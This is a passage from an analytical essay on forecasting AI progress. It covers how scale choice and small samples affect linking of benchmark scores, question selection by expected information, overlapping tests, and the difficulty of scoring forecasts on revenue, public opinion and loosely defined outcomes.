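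The choice of scale can matter as much as the data. For six systems with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, Costa obtained a slope of 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentage points. From the same 12 scores, one analyst could report that the new test preserves the old test's scale, and another that it stretches the scale by about a third. The two tests also differ in content and number of answer options, so no formula can make them fully equivalent.

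Both comparisons include too few systems to support firm conclusions. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope only if the change was at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change would require 31 shared systems for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU tests. The chance of detecting the small departure in the log-odds comparison was 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, so finding no change there is very weak evidence that none exists.

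The audit's evidence has the same weakness as the contests', since 52 of its 71 substantive measurements came from METR. Although 16 sources contributed, Costa calculates that this is equivalent to having 1.85 equally represented sources. Any bias in METR's methods would therefore affect most of the record.

One author chose the 62 systems, and Costa names four releases known to be missing. A different selection would change the count of seven, although it would not supply the computation figures that companies withhold. The slope of 1.21 is less certain than that count because it comes from only seven systems, its interval only just excludes 1, and the fitting method assumes the old horizons contain no error. Errors in those horizons would normally make the slope look too small, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so their errors are probably correlated and could bias the estimate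 in either direction. The audit supports the conclusion that nobody has measured the link properly more strongly than it supports any particular slope.

Missing computation figures also matter only to forecasts that use computation. Costa accepts that a forecast from release dates can be useful without them.

### Choosing questions by expected information

Organisers could choose questions by how much the answers would reveal. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely, and let H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The expected information from a yes-or-no question is

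H(average chance of yes) − average of H(chance if slow) and H(chance if fast).

Learning for certain which kind of progress is happening would be worth 1 bit.

| Question | Chance of yes if slow | Chance of yes if fast | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the record on a nearly solved test pass 95%? | 97% | 99% | 0.004 bits |
| Will the record on a hard test pass 50%? | 20% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
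| Will a certain company publish its score? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The hard test is worth about 70 times as much as the nearly solved one. The question about publication is the hardest of the three to forecast, and we learn nothing from it about the pace of progress.

However, organisers need these probabilities before the contest. They could ask a small pilot group, but in 2021 such a group would probably have given almost no chance to a MATH score of 50% within a year. Organisers relying on the calculation would then have dropped the question that turned out to be the most informative. A sensible organiser would keep a few questions about scores that look out of reach, and would avoid including several questions that the same model release is likely to settle.

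Selecting uncertain questions also makes forecasters' raw errors larger, so organisers would need to report them against a baseline.

Actual contests have chosen questions partly for other reasons. AI Futures Project chose the topics it thought most important to track for the 2026 survey, including benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. That is reasonable, because a revealing question about something trivial is of little use to decision-makers.

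*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions, such as how capabilities would develop under different levels of investment. These would help policymakers compare options, but many of them could never be checked against results, which are already scarce. If a contest asks the same question under four levels of spending, only one of the four versions can resolve.

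### Running old and new tests on the same systems

The most direct way to repair a broken series is to run both tests on a shared set of systems. Costa recommends choosing them from several model families and from across the old range of scores. The error in the slope is inversely proportional to the spread of these scores, so doubling the spread would cut the number of systems needed to roughly a quarter.

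To link scores on an old test to scores on a new one, testers have to run the same systems on both before the old test saturates. After that, the old test can only distinguish between weaker systems, which may all score near zero on the new one.

Costa also suggests retesting a fixed panel of models with downloadable weights. Anyone who keeps a copy of such a model can run it on a test written years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. But the strongest models are closed, so the panel would leave the top of the scale uncertain.

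Some other improvements to benchmarks make scores harder to compare over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* favours tests that add new questions every month, because models can't have memorized them. But each new batch may be slightly easier or harder than the last. Testers would have to repeat some secret questions, or rerun some models, to tell whether scores changed because of the questions or because of the AI.

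Of these remedies, overlapping tests seem most worth the effort, because they need more computing time but few new questions. They would give forecasters a longer history but no more independent outcomes.

### Forecasting outcomes outside benchmarks

Revenue, public opinion and completed projects don't saturate the way tests do, and they are often what people care about. The 2025 survey included several questions of this kind, and respondents generally did worse on them than on benchmark questions. They underestimated revenue by almost half, and they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from, and benchmarks are still better in that respect.

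The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so that question had no answer.

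One of the three answers was in doubt. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question about chemical and biological threats, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked them. Voiding it would have made the average score 0.14, so the organisers' ruling on this one question determined whether the crowd looked fairly good or no better than chance.

Forecasts of loosely defined outcomes are even harder to settle. *Hurtling through 2026* checks forecasts of what AI could do that year. One was about whether AI could turn a single paragraph of instructions into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an acclaimed existing game. Two AI models both rated this standard as unmet, but judging such a game is partly a matter of taste. Another forecast, about the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, was easy to settle because several AI systems scored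 a perfect 42 out of 42 that July.
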